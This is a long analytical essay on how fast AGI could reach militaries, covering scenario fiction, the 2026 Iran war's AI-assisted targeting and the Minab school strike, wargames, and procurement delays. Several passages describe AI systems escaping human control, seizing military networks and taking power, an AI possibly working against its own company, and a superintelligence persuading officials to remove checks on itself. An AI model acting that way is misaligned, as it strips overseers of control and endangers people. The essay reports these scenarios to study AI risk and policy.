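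On 27 May 2030 it takes total control of them. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI concludes that it faces a near-certain threat and responds worldwide. The two systems invisibly destroy each other and almost all advanced technology, returning people to seventeenth-century conditions without knowing who won. Zweibelson calls this a "phantasmal war", a conflict that attacks people's shared sense of reality and that they may not notice.

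The first half of the story depends on research. Zweibelson imagines an AI that can write a doctoral dissertation in a month, copies itself a thousand times and uses the results to improve itself. He draws heavily on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and on Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, so a military publisher has published an argument largely from AI safety. In the second half, the conflict escalates accidentally on the largest possible scale because the Chinese AGI treats a supposedly defensive takeover as preparation for an attack.

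In Zweibelson's story, about three and a half years pass between the first AGI and the takeover. That is long enough for a good deal of procurement, but Zweibelson doesn't describe any. Somebody would have had to connect one system to thousands of separate military networks, some deliberately isolated from the others. Perhaps an AGI could do much of that work itself, but then the takeover date would depend on its ability to get past those barriers, and the story assumes that ability.

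Zweibelson also suggests that a nuclear-armed country might strike first if it believed that a rival was about to complete an AGI. In that case the war would begin before either side had automated anything. Its timing would depend on how fast leaders believed research was moving, even if they were wrong.

### AI in the 2026 war against Iran

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best available test of whether faster decisions win wars. Maven, the Palantir software that had spread through the US military by then, helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor. One of those strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

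*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the software combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to attack each target, and suggested routes and weapons. Anthropic's Claude, then part of the system, could sort potential targets by type and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, nearly repeated Boyd's argument when he said AI let American leaders make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

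This wasn't hyperwar as Allen and Husain define it. Officers were supposed to review every target before a strike, and Iran had no comparable system to race against. The software also wasn't always reliable. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions. Those figures may well have improved since, but a Ukrainian drone developer interviewed for the same article said automatic targeting caught fewer than half of targets because the rest were camouflaged.

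Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the United States and Israel would have struck on the first day without Maven. A well-prepared air force can open a war at great speed without such software. In 1991, after five months of preparation, the coalition against Iraq flew more than 2,000 sorties in the first 24 hours of the war.

The pace also dropped after the first day. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If that count and the first-day figure cover the same forces, the average for the remaining 37 days was about 325 a day, or a third of the opening rate. A large stock of targets chosen before the war would explain the slowdown, as would limits on aircraft, crews and weapons, but software that can produce a new list in minutes would not.

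### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts differ somewhat.

Most accounts agree that the original mistake was an outdated entry in the American targeting database. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the database still listed it as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts had noticed, but nobody had corrected the main database.

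The dispute is over what AI contributed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former officials who blamed the people who had built the target list over decades. They said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and this target was neither. In September, Bloomberg gave AI a larger role, based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. According to EconoTimes' summary, Maven had recommended the school as one of that day's targets, some staff had trusted the recommendations too much, and target-list work that used to take hours had taken minutes. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

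These accounts are partly compatible. People could have produced an outdated record that Maven then used to recommend the target. It is harder to tell whether a slower review would have caught the error. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had shared the final checks, each would have had just under half an hour per target. But Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new images with old ones, so an extra day with the same record might not have helped. An internet search would have helped, and AI could have done one in seconds.

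Part of the failure was institutional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a note from an analyst who had identified the school was missed, and that a replacement for the flawed database was delayed. ProPublica found that the Trump administration had sidelined a plan to reduce civilian deaths in 2025, and Bloomberg's sources said no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site. The military was quicker to adopt software that speeds up strikes than to fix the data and checks the software depended on.

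According to KEYT, Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, received the inquiry's findings in April, but the Pentagon hadn't published them by late November. Meanwhile, the command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the checks work, they could make targeting safer without slowing it.

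### Ammunition, politics and the length of wars

Even perfect targeting would not have made the war short. O'Connor reports that by July, Cooper had told Washington the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

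Husain and Allen claim that robots simplify logistics because they mainly need energy and ammunition, but these are often what runs out. Suppose an air force starts a war with 3,000 missiles and receives 100 more each month. If it fires 100 a day, it runs out in about a month. If better software lets it fire 300 a day, it runs out in about ten days. In both cases it can then fire only about three a day, however quickly it chooses targets. In 2011, several European air forces ran short of precision bombs less than a month into their campaign against Libya, a much weaker opponent.

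The extra speed would matter a great deal if those ten days were enough to end the war. An AGI that could disable weapons through the enemy's networks might not need many missiles, and the war against Iran doesn't rule out that possibility. But the war is evidence against the more modest claim that a government will give up if thousands of targets are destroyed quickly and its head of state is killed on the first day.

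Husain accepted in 2017 that people would choose when to start wars, and they also have to agree to end them. Iran didn't need to make decisions as quickly as the United States did, because it could keep most tankers out of the strait and wait while American support for the war fell.

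## How scenarios and wargames fix their own clocks

Somebody has to choose how much time passes between events in a scenario or wargame, and that choice can determine what looks slow before anyone considers the evidence. An army can't buy anything in a game that covers one week, but it can buy nearly anything if each move covers five years.

Exercises about AGI mostly take one of four forms. A dated narrative tells one story in order. A set of end states describes several worlds that might exist after AGI. A crisis game starts players just after something has gone wrong. A turn-based game lets players make repeated moves while AI improves.

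### A story told month by month

The best-known dated narrative is *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

Writing this way forces authors to explain how each period leads to the next, so they can't jump from a clever chatbot to superintelligence. But the length of each period also affects which events they include. The story covers mid-2025 to the end of 2026 in five chapters, then switches to one chapter a month in January 2027. An author with a month to fill looks for events that fit in a month, such as a research breakthrough, a theft or a presidential order, rather than a budget cycle, which takes longer.

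AI 2027 mentions the slowness of Pentagon procurement in one sentence, in late 2026. After that, most of the government's actions take only a chapter or two, and nobody has to wait for Congress to approve funding. In February 2027 the president adds security requirements to an existing contract. In May the government demands security clearances for the company's staff within two months, and most arrive in time. In October officials join a committee that oversees the company.

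Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to monthly chapter headings because their forecasts had more happening in each month, so the headings didn't produce the dates. They thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times slower or faster. At the slow end, those events would last until the end of 2031, and an army that needs 24 months to field a model could do so twice in that time. Their range therefore includes a future in which procurement matters a great deal, but someone who reads only the story won't see it.

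AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes a different assumption by giving the leading company two rivals only one month behind, whereas *AI 2027* put the other companies three to nine months behind. The leading company therefore loses its lead if it pauses for a month to check its model.

### Grading the predictions

Dates are useful in a scenario because they can turn out to be wrong. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's first year with what had happened. They scored each numerical prediction for pace, where 1 means reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July 2026, their preliminary estimate rose to about 75%.

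Individual measures differ widely from the average. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, while companies in the story reached that level in June.

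The 65% itself depends on how one averages the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped similar predictions and averaged the groups, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they consider that a worse measure. They also had to choose which version of a prediction to test. The length of the coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of their original model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error.

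These scores imply later dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this stretch would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, and allowing for this gave them mid-2028 to mid-2030. At 75%, counting from the story's publication in April 2025 and without that allowance, the stretch would run from about August 2027 to late 2028. Superintelligence would therefore arrive about one to two and a half years later than in the story. That delay matters a lot to a company, but an army that needs 24 months to field a model would have time for one extra model at most.

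The grades are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted 2025 and 2026 largely by extending existing trends, and the big effects of AI on AI research come later in the scenario. A good score for 2025 supports those trends but mostly doesn't test whether an explosion would follow.

The grades are weaker still on institutions. The story gives numbers for benchmarks, revenue and chips, but it describes the Pentagon's adoption of AI only as "slow". That could describe Maven and even GenAI.mil, which gained users quickly but changed less about how they worked. People who expect procurement to set the pace could fix this by writing a dated story of their own, predicting, for example, the month by which half of the Army's brigades will plan their operations with AI agents. In a less elaborate scenario published in August 2021, Kokotajlo got many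 things wrong but foresaw wide controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Readers can judge both the hits and the misses because he wrote his predictions down in advance.

### Eight futures without dates

RAND has published scenarios that avoid dates altogether. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describe eight worlds, which they sort by who gains power and by how centralised the development of AGI is:

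| Who gains power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| America's adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 experts and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability. They stress that the scenarios aren't predictions. They assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative, but they don't say when it will arrive. The AGI Coup scenario, in which AI systems escape human control and work together to take power, could therefore be set in 2028 or 2060.

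The set does contain a few relative delays. In The New '90s, America's rivals create AGI more than a year after America does and are years behind in putting it to use. The value of a one-year lead depends on how fast research is moving, which the scenario doesn't specify. If AI has made research ten times faster, a one-year lead amounts to ten years of progress at today's pace.

Centralisation also depends partly on speed. One country stays in front only if its research moves faster than others can copy, buy or steal the results. Pavel and colleagues discuss many factors that affect this, including chip costs and export controls, and they admit that a fast follower might get most of the benefits anyway. A reader who places the future in the right-hand column has therefore already made a guess about pace.

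Both drivers appear in the set. In The AGI Coup, companies use AI for AI research and quickly get superhuman systems. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains influence because it leads in commercialising AGI and integrating it into society, which is much closer to Ding's account of how great powers rise. The table presents the scenarios as alternatives, but some could happen one after the other. The United States might enjoy The New '90s for five years and then fall behind as China adopted the technology more widely. A set of end states can't easily show this sequence because it has no timeline.

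A study can reasonably omit a timeline when timing isn't its subject. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also does not assess whether or when AGI will emerge, to focus on how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses such a study to decide what to do first.

### A workshop set in 2030

As a compromise, Canadian officials fixed the year and varied how far AI had advanced. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials and AI researchers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report in *AI National Security Scenarios* that the organisers set the scenarios in 2030 and considered five paths to that year, from a stall in AI progress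 to superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that they could have chosen 2027 or 2035, and that this would simply have changed how likely each level of AI was. But the date also affects how long institutions have had to adapt. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, armies would have only recently given their staff chatbots. By 2035 they would have had another eight years to reorganise, so the same AI could have quite different effects.

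The organisers combined the five paths with two other questions, whether people could control the AI and how many actors were at the frontier. From the 30 resulting combinations they chose five scenarios, three of which involve superintelligence by 2030. The organisers skipped AGI as a separate stage because they expected it to lead to superintelligence almost immediately, once someone ran many copies of it at high speed. By choosing these scenarios, they fixed the length of that step in advance, although it is one of the main things in dispute.

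The speed at which governments and firms adopt AI appears in a list of other variables, most of which the scenarios leave out or take for granted. Adoption comes closest to setting the pace in the scenario where AI progress stalls. Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect that even if AI stopped improving in 2026, it would transform the world over the following years as organisations put it to use, much as electricity did.

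Cass-Beggs and da Mota had good reason to choose extreme cases, since governments neglect them. They argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible not to prepare. But three scenarios out of five should not be read as a 60% chance.

### Crises that start after the breakthrough

In RAND's "Day After" games, the players have little influence over how fast AI develops because the important development has already happened. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game called Robot Insurgency, in which 10 to 16 players act as the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Each run lasts two hours and needs no preparation.

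The players begin with intelligence reports about a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, which has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. An expert briefs them, and their imaginary staffs give them a list of possible responses. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

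The game takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, but the organisers tell players to assume that technology and politics are otherwise much the same as today, with similar vulnerabilities. This keeps the briefing short, but it also means that AI has learned to seize factories while the people defending them have made almost no progress. If players conclude that government is hopelessly slow, that is partly because the game assumes it.

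The game covers one week, so players can use only what the government already owns, which depends on procurement years earlier. In all four runs they wanted to shut down infected machines but concluded that the government had little ability to do it. They also wanted backup systems for utilities and a way to analyse unfamiliar AI quickly, which the government would need to fund and build long before the attack. In some sessions the organisers ask players to work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it, which brings in the earlier years that the game leaves out.

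A second game, Two Moonshots, starts slightly earlier. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran it six times and describe it in another *Infinite Potential* report. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company asks for government help because it has passed a test that it says amounts to AGI.

The 12-month timeline is only a Chinese target, and players debated whether to believe the technical claims. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about safety and were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. If the reports had described a 12-year programme, the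 same people might well have recommended something else.

### One year in monthly and yearly turns

A turn-based game lets players see the results of their decisions and try again. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise run by the *AI 2027* team, in which he played the AI. Each 30-minute round stands for a few months, and the AI becomes more capable from round to round. The rules set that progress, so repeating the exercise would provide no evidence that real AI will improve so quickly, though it could provide evidence about how people would behave if it did.

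Playing time also limits the period a game can cover. If each round represents three months, a six-hour game of 12 rounds covers three years. If each round represents one month, the same game covers one year and ends before an army with a 24-month procurement process receives anything it orders.

The length of a turn can also change who gets to respond. Imagine a year with four events. In February, a company discovers that its new AI can break into most corporate networks. In April, foreign spies steal it. In July, a rival company releases an equally capable AI to the public. In October, the spies use the stolen AI to shut down several ports.

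The company can respond to an event within a month, the regulator needs six months to bring in an emergency rule, and the army needs 24 months to field a new defence. In the monthly game, players learn what happened each month and give new orders at the start of the next. In the yearly game, they give orders each January and learn about all four events at the end of the year.

| | Company | Regulator | Army |
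|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to respond | Under a month | 6 months | 24 months |
| Monthly turns: responses in effect by the end of the year | All four | Two, in September and November | None |
| Yearly turns: responses in effect by the end of the year | None | None | None |
| Yearly turns: responses in effect a year later, if every order takes one turn | All four | All four | All four |

The company drives most of the action when turns last a month. If they last a year instead, the company has to wait 11 months to respond to its own discovery, while the army fields a new defence in half the time it would really need, so by the end of the second year the two seem equally fast.

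The events may change too. In the monthly game, the company could improve its security in March, before the spies arrive. If that stopped the theft, the attack on the ports might never happen. In the yearly game, nobody can respond to the discovery in time, so players may conclude that the attack was inevitable.

Short turns can cause the opposite mistake. If every order in the monthly game takes effect by the next turn, the army fields its new defence in one month instead of two years. A careful designer would separate the time between decisions from the time needed to carry them out. Players could decide every month while an umpire kept a calendar of unfinished orders. The army's defence would appear on the calendar from March, where players could see that delivery was two years away.

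Turn length may also affect how violent a game becomes. In Intelligence Rising, developed by researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State, teams play governments and AI companies. Its developers found that governments that thought they were losing the race sometimes used military force to stop the leader, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A government can order an attack in one turn, but catching up by training engineers and reorganising ministries takes many. If turns are short and the game ends soon, force may look like the only option that works in time.

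### Rehearsing decisions without predicting dates

People who run these games reply that they aren't trying to estimate when AGI will arrive. Girven, who works on RAND's games, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". The game Intelligence Rising has a similar purpose. CSER, a Cambridge research centre, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the game lets decision-makers test their assumptions. Like a fire drill, a game can be useful without predicting when the event will happen.

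Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, add that leaders rarely choose their crises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 overturned George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope for stable relations with Moscow. They argue that since nobody can know exactly how AI will develop, governments should prepare for events that leaders could be forced to deal with this decade. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), likewise aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes.

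This is a good answer to the complaint that a game has the wrong date. It works less well when the pace changes the decision that players are rehearsing, as it did in Two Moonshots. Officials who practise only one-week crises get better at using emergency powers but get no practice at choosing what to buy two years earlier. They may also remember the speed of the AI more vividly than the instruction that set it.

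RAND could test how much this matters by giving two sets of players the same crisis and telling one that AGI is a year away and the other that it is ten years away. A government could act on any advice the two groups shared, but it would need evidence about pace before following the rest. The Robot Insurgency players already looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, and suggested strengthening the cyber defences of utilities and military communications. Those measures would probably make sense on either timetable too, although a government expecting AGI within a year would have to start with what it could install by then.

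## Which delays each side leaves out

To prepare for AGI, a government needs to know which delays come between a better model and the event it is worried about. AI-safety forecasters mostly count the delays before a laboratory has the model, while procurement analysts mostly count those after an institution decides to use it.

| Delay | Who counts it | Who omits or shortens it | What it does to the dates |
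|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Forethought | Steckler | Postpones each better model, even if AI does all the thinking |
| Training runs | Kokotajlo and colleagues, who allow about three weeks for one model | Steckler; Forethought's basic simulation | Adds weeks or months to each new model |
| Chips and power | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Steckler, for secret networks | Allen and Husain, who take an army's computers for granted | Limits both the number of experiments and the number of users |
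| Trust and testing | Narayanan and Kapoor; Steckler | Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose AI wins officials over within months | Adds months for an office tool and years for a complex weapon |
| Legal authority | Narayanan and Kapoor; Steckler | Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose governments waive the rules | Can block a use indefinitely, or disappear in a day if a government changes the rule |
| Budgets | Plumb and Horowitz; Steckler | Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose factories run on private money | Adds about two years for a new military programme and nothing for a company's own use |
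| Data access | Goldfarb and Lindsay; Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Adds months for each secret network |
| Doctrine | Horowitz; Steckler | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Adds years before an army fights differently, but not before it switches a tool on |
| Manufacturing | Steckler; Kokotajlo and colleagues, at about five times wartime speed | Forethought's software-only simulations | Delays weapons and robots but not software |
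| The adversary's response | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Goldfarb and Lindsay | Narayanan and Kapoor, who exclude military AI | Theft and fear bring dates forward, while sabotage and decoys push them back |

A study can reasonably leave out a delay that doesn't affect its question. Steckler can study how the military fields drones without asking how long training runs take, because the drones can use a model that already exists. Forethought can ignore drone factories because better software doesn't need them. But it is a mistake to use a date from one group to answer the other group's question, for example by assuming that an army will have superhuman AI in the same month that a laboratory builds it.

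### How *AI 2027* puts its AI to work

*AI 2027* does describe how AI gets from the laboratory to the military. It has one sentence about slow Pentagon procurement, in late 2026, with a footnote in which Kokotajlo and colleagues have the Pentagon hire OpenBrain through an "other transaction agreement" and give the work a DX rating, which puts it ahead of other orders. They aren't at all confident that this is the most likely arrangement, but it saves time later in the story. When the government wants a say in running the company in October 2027, it amends the existing contract instead of starting a new one. The contracting delay therefore happens only once, before much depends on it.

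The Defense Department signed contracts with AI companies earlier than in AI 2027, which puts this step in late 2026. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project pointed out that by the summer of 2025 the department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four companies. But according to FutureSearch, Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk only seven months after it had signed for $200 million. AI 2027 has something milder in May 2027, when some OpenBrain employees lose their access or their jobs, partly because they sympathise with AI safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues thus overestimated how long it would take to sign a contract, but they left out a quarrel between the government and a leading AI company, which can delay use even after both have signed.

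Slow institutions even help OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note that Congress and the courts don't stop the company because they are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. An institution that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to restrain others who use it.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that may be working against the company, and OpenBrain soon has Agent-5, which is far better than any human at AI research. By December 2027, senior officials and military leaders are talking to it directly, with separate copies on secure computers for classified work. Half a year later it has nearly complete autonomy. Officials trust it because its advice is excellent, nothing has visibly gone wrong and China is only a few months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that the story would still work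 if the AI lobbied no better than a typical corporate lobbyist. This explains why officials would want to use Agent-5, but not how security staff approve it for secret networks in a few weeks or why agencies that guard their data from one another agree to share it.

In one ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese governments waive red tape in special economic zones in 2028, and AI directs the construction of factories there. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, so the builders don't have to wait for Congress to fund them. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones and follow instructions from their phones. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down to build a safer AI, yet robot production is still on course for the same output by the middle of the year, so Kokotajlo and colleagues probably don't put much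 weight on the exact month.

AI 2027 gives reasons for expecting robot production to grow so quickly. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so a tenth of its car factories might be able to make 100,000 robots a month. The scenario assumes that factories would convert about five times faster than in the Second World War, because AI would guide every worker and track every part. It also cites, with great caution, a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a giant data centre in about a tenth of the normal time. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and took about three years to reach peak output. At five times the speed, that would take about seven months.

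The early growth depends on taking over existing factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that a robot economy would double in about a year if it had to supply itself. At that rate, going from 100,000 robots a month to a million would take a little over three doublings, or more than three years, but in the story it takes only months. Most of the first million robots a month must therefore come from plants, parts and workers that the zones get from the ordinary economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that trade would shorten the doubling time. Their evidence for the one-year figure is also rough. They calculate that a modern car factory produces more than its own weight in cars each year, but it assembles parts from many other plants and can't make the steel, chips or machine tools for a second factory.

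Kokotajlo and colleagues argue for shorter delays in contracting, trust and manufacturing, but they leave out several others without an argument. Agent-5 proves itself as a strategist in wargames and simulations, but nobody tests the new weapons in realistic conditions, trains units to use them or rewrites doctrine. New drugs, by contrast, still move through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed. Fear of China might well persuade generals to skip trials that a drug regulator would insist on. But somebody would still have to find out whether the weapons worked, and AI could do only part of that in simulation.

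Real governments have suspended rules for the AI industry, but on a smaller scale than in *AI 2027*, whose zones remove most of the rules for new industries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Grants Further Regulatory Relief from Burdensome EPA Restrictions* (2026) describes exemptions that keep existing plants open by letting certain chemical manufacturers, including suppliers to the chip industry, follow older emissions standards for two years. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* describes an earlier order directing agencies to speed up permits and environmental reviews for data centres that cost at least $500 million, add more than 100 megawatts of demand or protect national security.

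More capable AI can also make a government more cautious. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the Trump administration began to rethink its removal of AI rules partly because advanced models had bypassed their guardrails. AI progress could therefore make special zones politically impossible even as it makes them attractive.

### What a focus on procurement leaves out

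The AI Futures Project argues that slow diffusion is much less of a concern inside AI companies, because they are the first to use their own models. These companies also face little regulation and know how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly leave this internal use out of their original essay because they expect AI's benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. But a model that writes code and protects servers for the company that built it is already in use, even if nobody outside the company knows it exists.

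OpenBrain still depends partly on its customers. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* notes that a research budget depends on expected profits. OpenBrain uses at least 80% of its computing for research in 2027, and the reviewer doubts that real investors would pay for this without enormous revenue. Slow adoption by customers could therefore hold back research too, because the company might buy fewer chips and run fewer experiments. So far, this hasn't delayed the story's timetable, since OpenAI's revenue in 2025 slightly exceeded the prediction.

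The reviewer also thinks Kokotajlo and colleagues underestimate the delay from experiments. One source told the reviewer that a new design has to succeed at 10 or 12 increasing sizes before it goes into a major training run, and each experiment can take days or weeks. The reviewer therefore guesses that automated coders would make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast, rather than the four or five times in the forecast.

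Outside the laboratory, the two sides disagree partly about whose adoption matters. Narayanan and Kapoor study cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, but the AI Futures Project thinks the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, hire technicians and train its doctors, whereas a doctor can now get a chatbot's opinion of a treatment plan by typing in a question. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

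These figures show that people can go around their institutions, but asking AI for a second opinion is very different from letting it treat the patient. Whether the boldest user sets the pace depends on how many others have to cooperate. One company can start an intelligence explosion alone, and one official can ask a chatbot for a tariff policy, as some reporters suspected had happened in the White House in April 2025 (the government denied it). But a captain who wants to connect a fleet's computers needs other people to cooperate.

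AI use in the American government fits this pattern. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But Denford, Dawson and Desouza concluded from federal contracts that the government was still experimenting with AI (*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, 2026). Rogelberg reported that fewer than half of the Pentagon's staff used AI, even after the 1,775% increase the Pentagon claimed (*The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, 2026).

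Competition between countries could push institutions to move faster. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on a May 2025 debate between Lifland and Kapoor, suggests that people who focus on diffusion at home may overlook rivalry with China. The AI Futures Project similarly criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for excluding military AI. It expects military competition to stop the government from restraining civilian AI companies, because the armed forces depend on their models. Neither argument shows that rushed systems would work. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that oversight from purchase to deployment can decide whether an AI programme succeeds, and a government that skips it may have to withdraw the system later.

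AI might also do the work of integrating itself into an organisation. The AI Futures Project grants that factories and robots present more barriers than offices do, but it expects AI to help with the engineering and the bureaucracy. It also suggests that a laboratory could use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. An AI that fills in a security form in a minute leaves the check in place. Persuading officials to abolish the form would save far more time, but it would remove a check on the AI and be much harder to undo if the AI turned out to be untrustworthy.

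### An illustrative sum

A hypothetical example shows how much these delays matter. Suppose that an army needs 24 months to get money into its budget, then 6 to agree a contract, 9 to approve the system, and 18 to write doctrine and train users. A new weapon needs all four steps and takes 57 months, while a tool that the army can buy from existing funds and use without new doctrine needs only the contract and the approval, which take 15 months.

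| Use | Wait | Wait if every delay halves |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside the laboratory that built it | 0 months | 0 months |
| Software tool bought from existing funds | 15 months | 7.5 months |
| New weapon | 57 months | 28.5 months |

Suppose a company's AI takes over its research in January 2027 and produces a superhuman successor 12 months later. If the army also begins both purchases in January 2027, the software tool arrives in April 2028, three months after the superhuman AI, and the weapon arrives in October 2031. If the army's delays are all halved, the tool arrives in August 2027, five months before the superhuman AI, but the weapon arrives in May 2029, more than a year after it.

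To get the weapon into service within the 12 months, the army would have to speed up every step almost fivefold, even without counting the time to build the weapon. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume about the same speed-up for converting factories.

Less drastic changes have uneven effects. An emergency vote that removed the whole budget delay would cut the weapon's total time to 33 months but wouldn't speed up the software tool. If AI halved the time for contracts, approval, doctrine and training but couldn't change the budget calendar, the weapon would take 40.5 months. Starting doctrine and training when the army begins negotiating the contract would save nearly as much time, bringing the total to 42 months, without requiring anyone to work faster.

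The length of the research loop is at least as uncertain as any of these delays. At the slow end of Kokotajlo and colleagues' range, the loop would take 60 months instead of 12, and even the new weapon would arrive before it finished. An army that looks slow compared with a 12-month loop would then look just about fast enough.

### What the two sides agreed on in November 2025

The joint Asterisk article grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until it represented the views of both sides.

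Their agreement depends on what they call "strong AGI", meaning AI systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, so that they can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until such systems exist, both sides expect industries to hand over tasks to AI slowly, as they become convinced that it is reliable and build the systems and routines it needs. For weaker AI, *AI 2027* therefore accepts most of the institutional delays in the table.

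Both sides also expected AI's abilities to remain uneven. They thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would beat human experts on all the main benchmarks of the time. Yet none of them would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* side only barely agreed. That part of the agreement has weakened since 2026, when Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

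The two sides also differ in a footnote, where the *AI 2027* side thinks AI might stop behaving like a normal technology somewhat before strong AGI, particularly if it spends a long time being better than people at most jobs but not all. In the illustrative army, such an AI might already be shortening approvals and training while still failing at other tasks.

The main disagreement is over whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, because they see AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings and believe much of what an AI must learn is specific to each workplace. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. *AI 2027* gives strong AGI a better-than-even chance of arriving within a decade.

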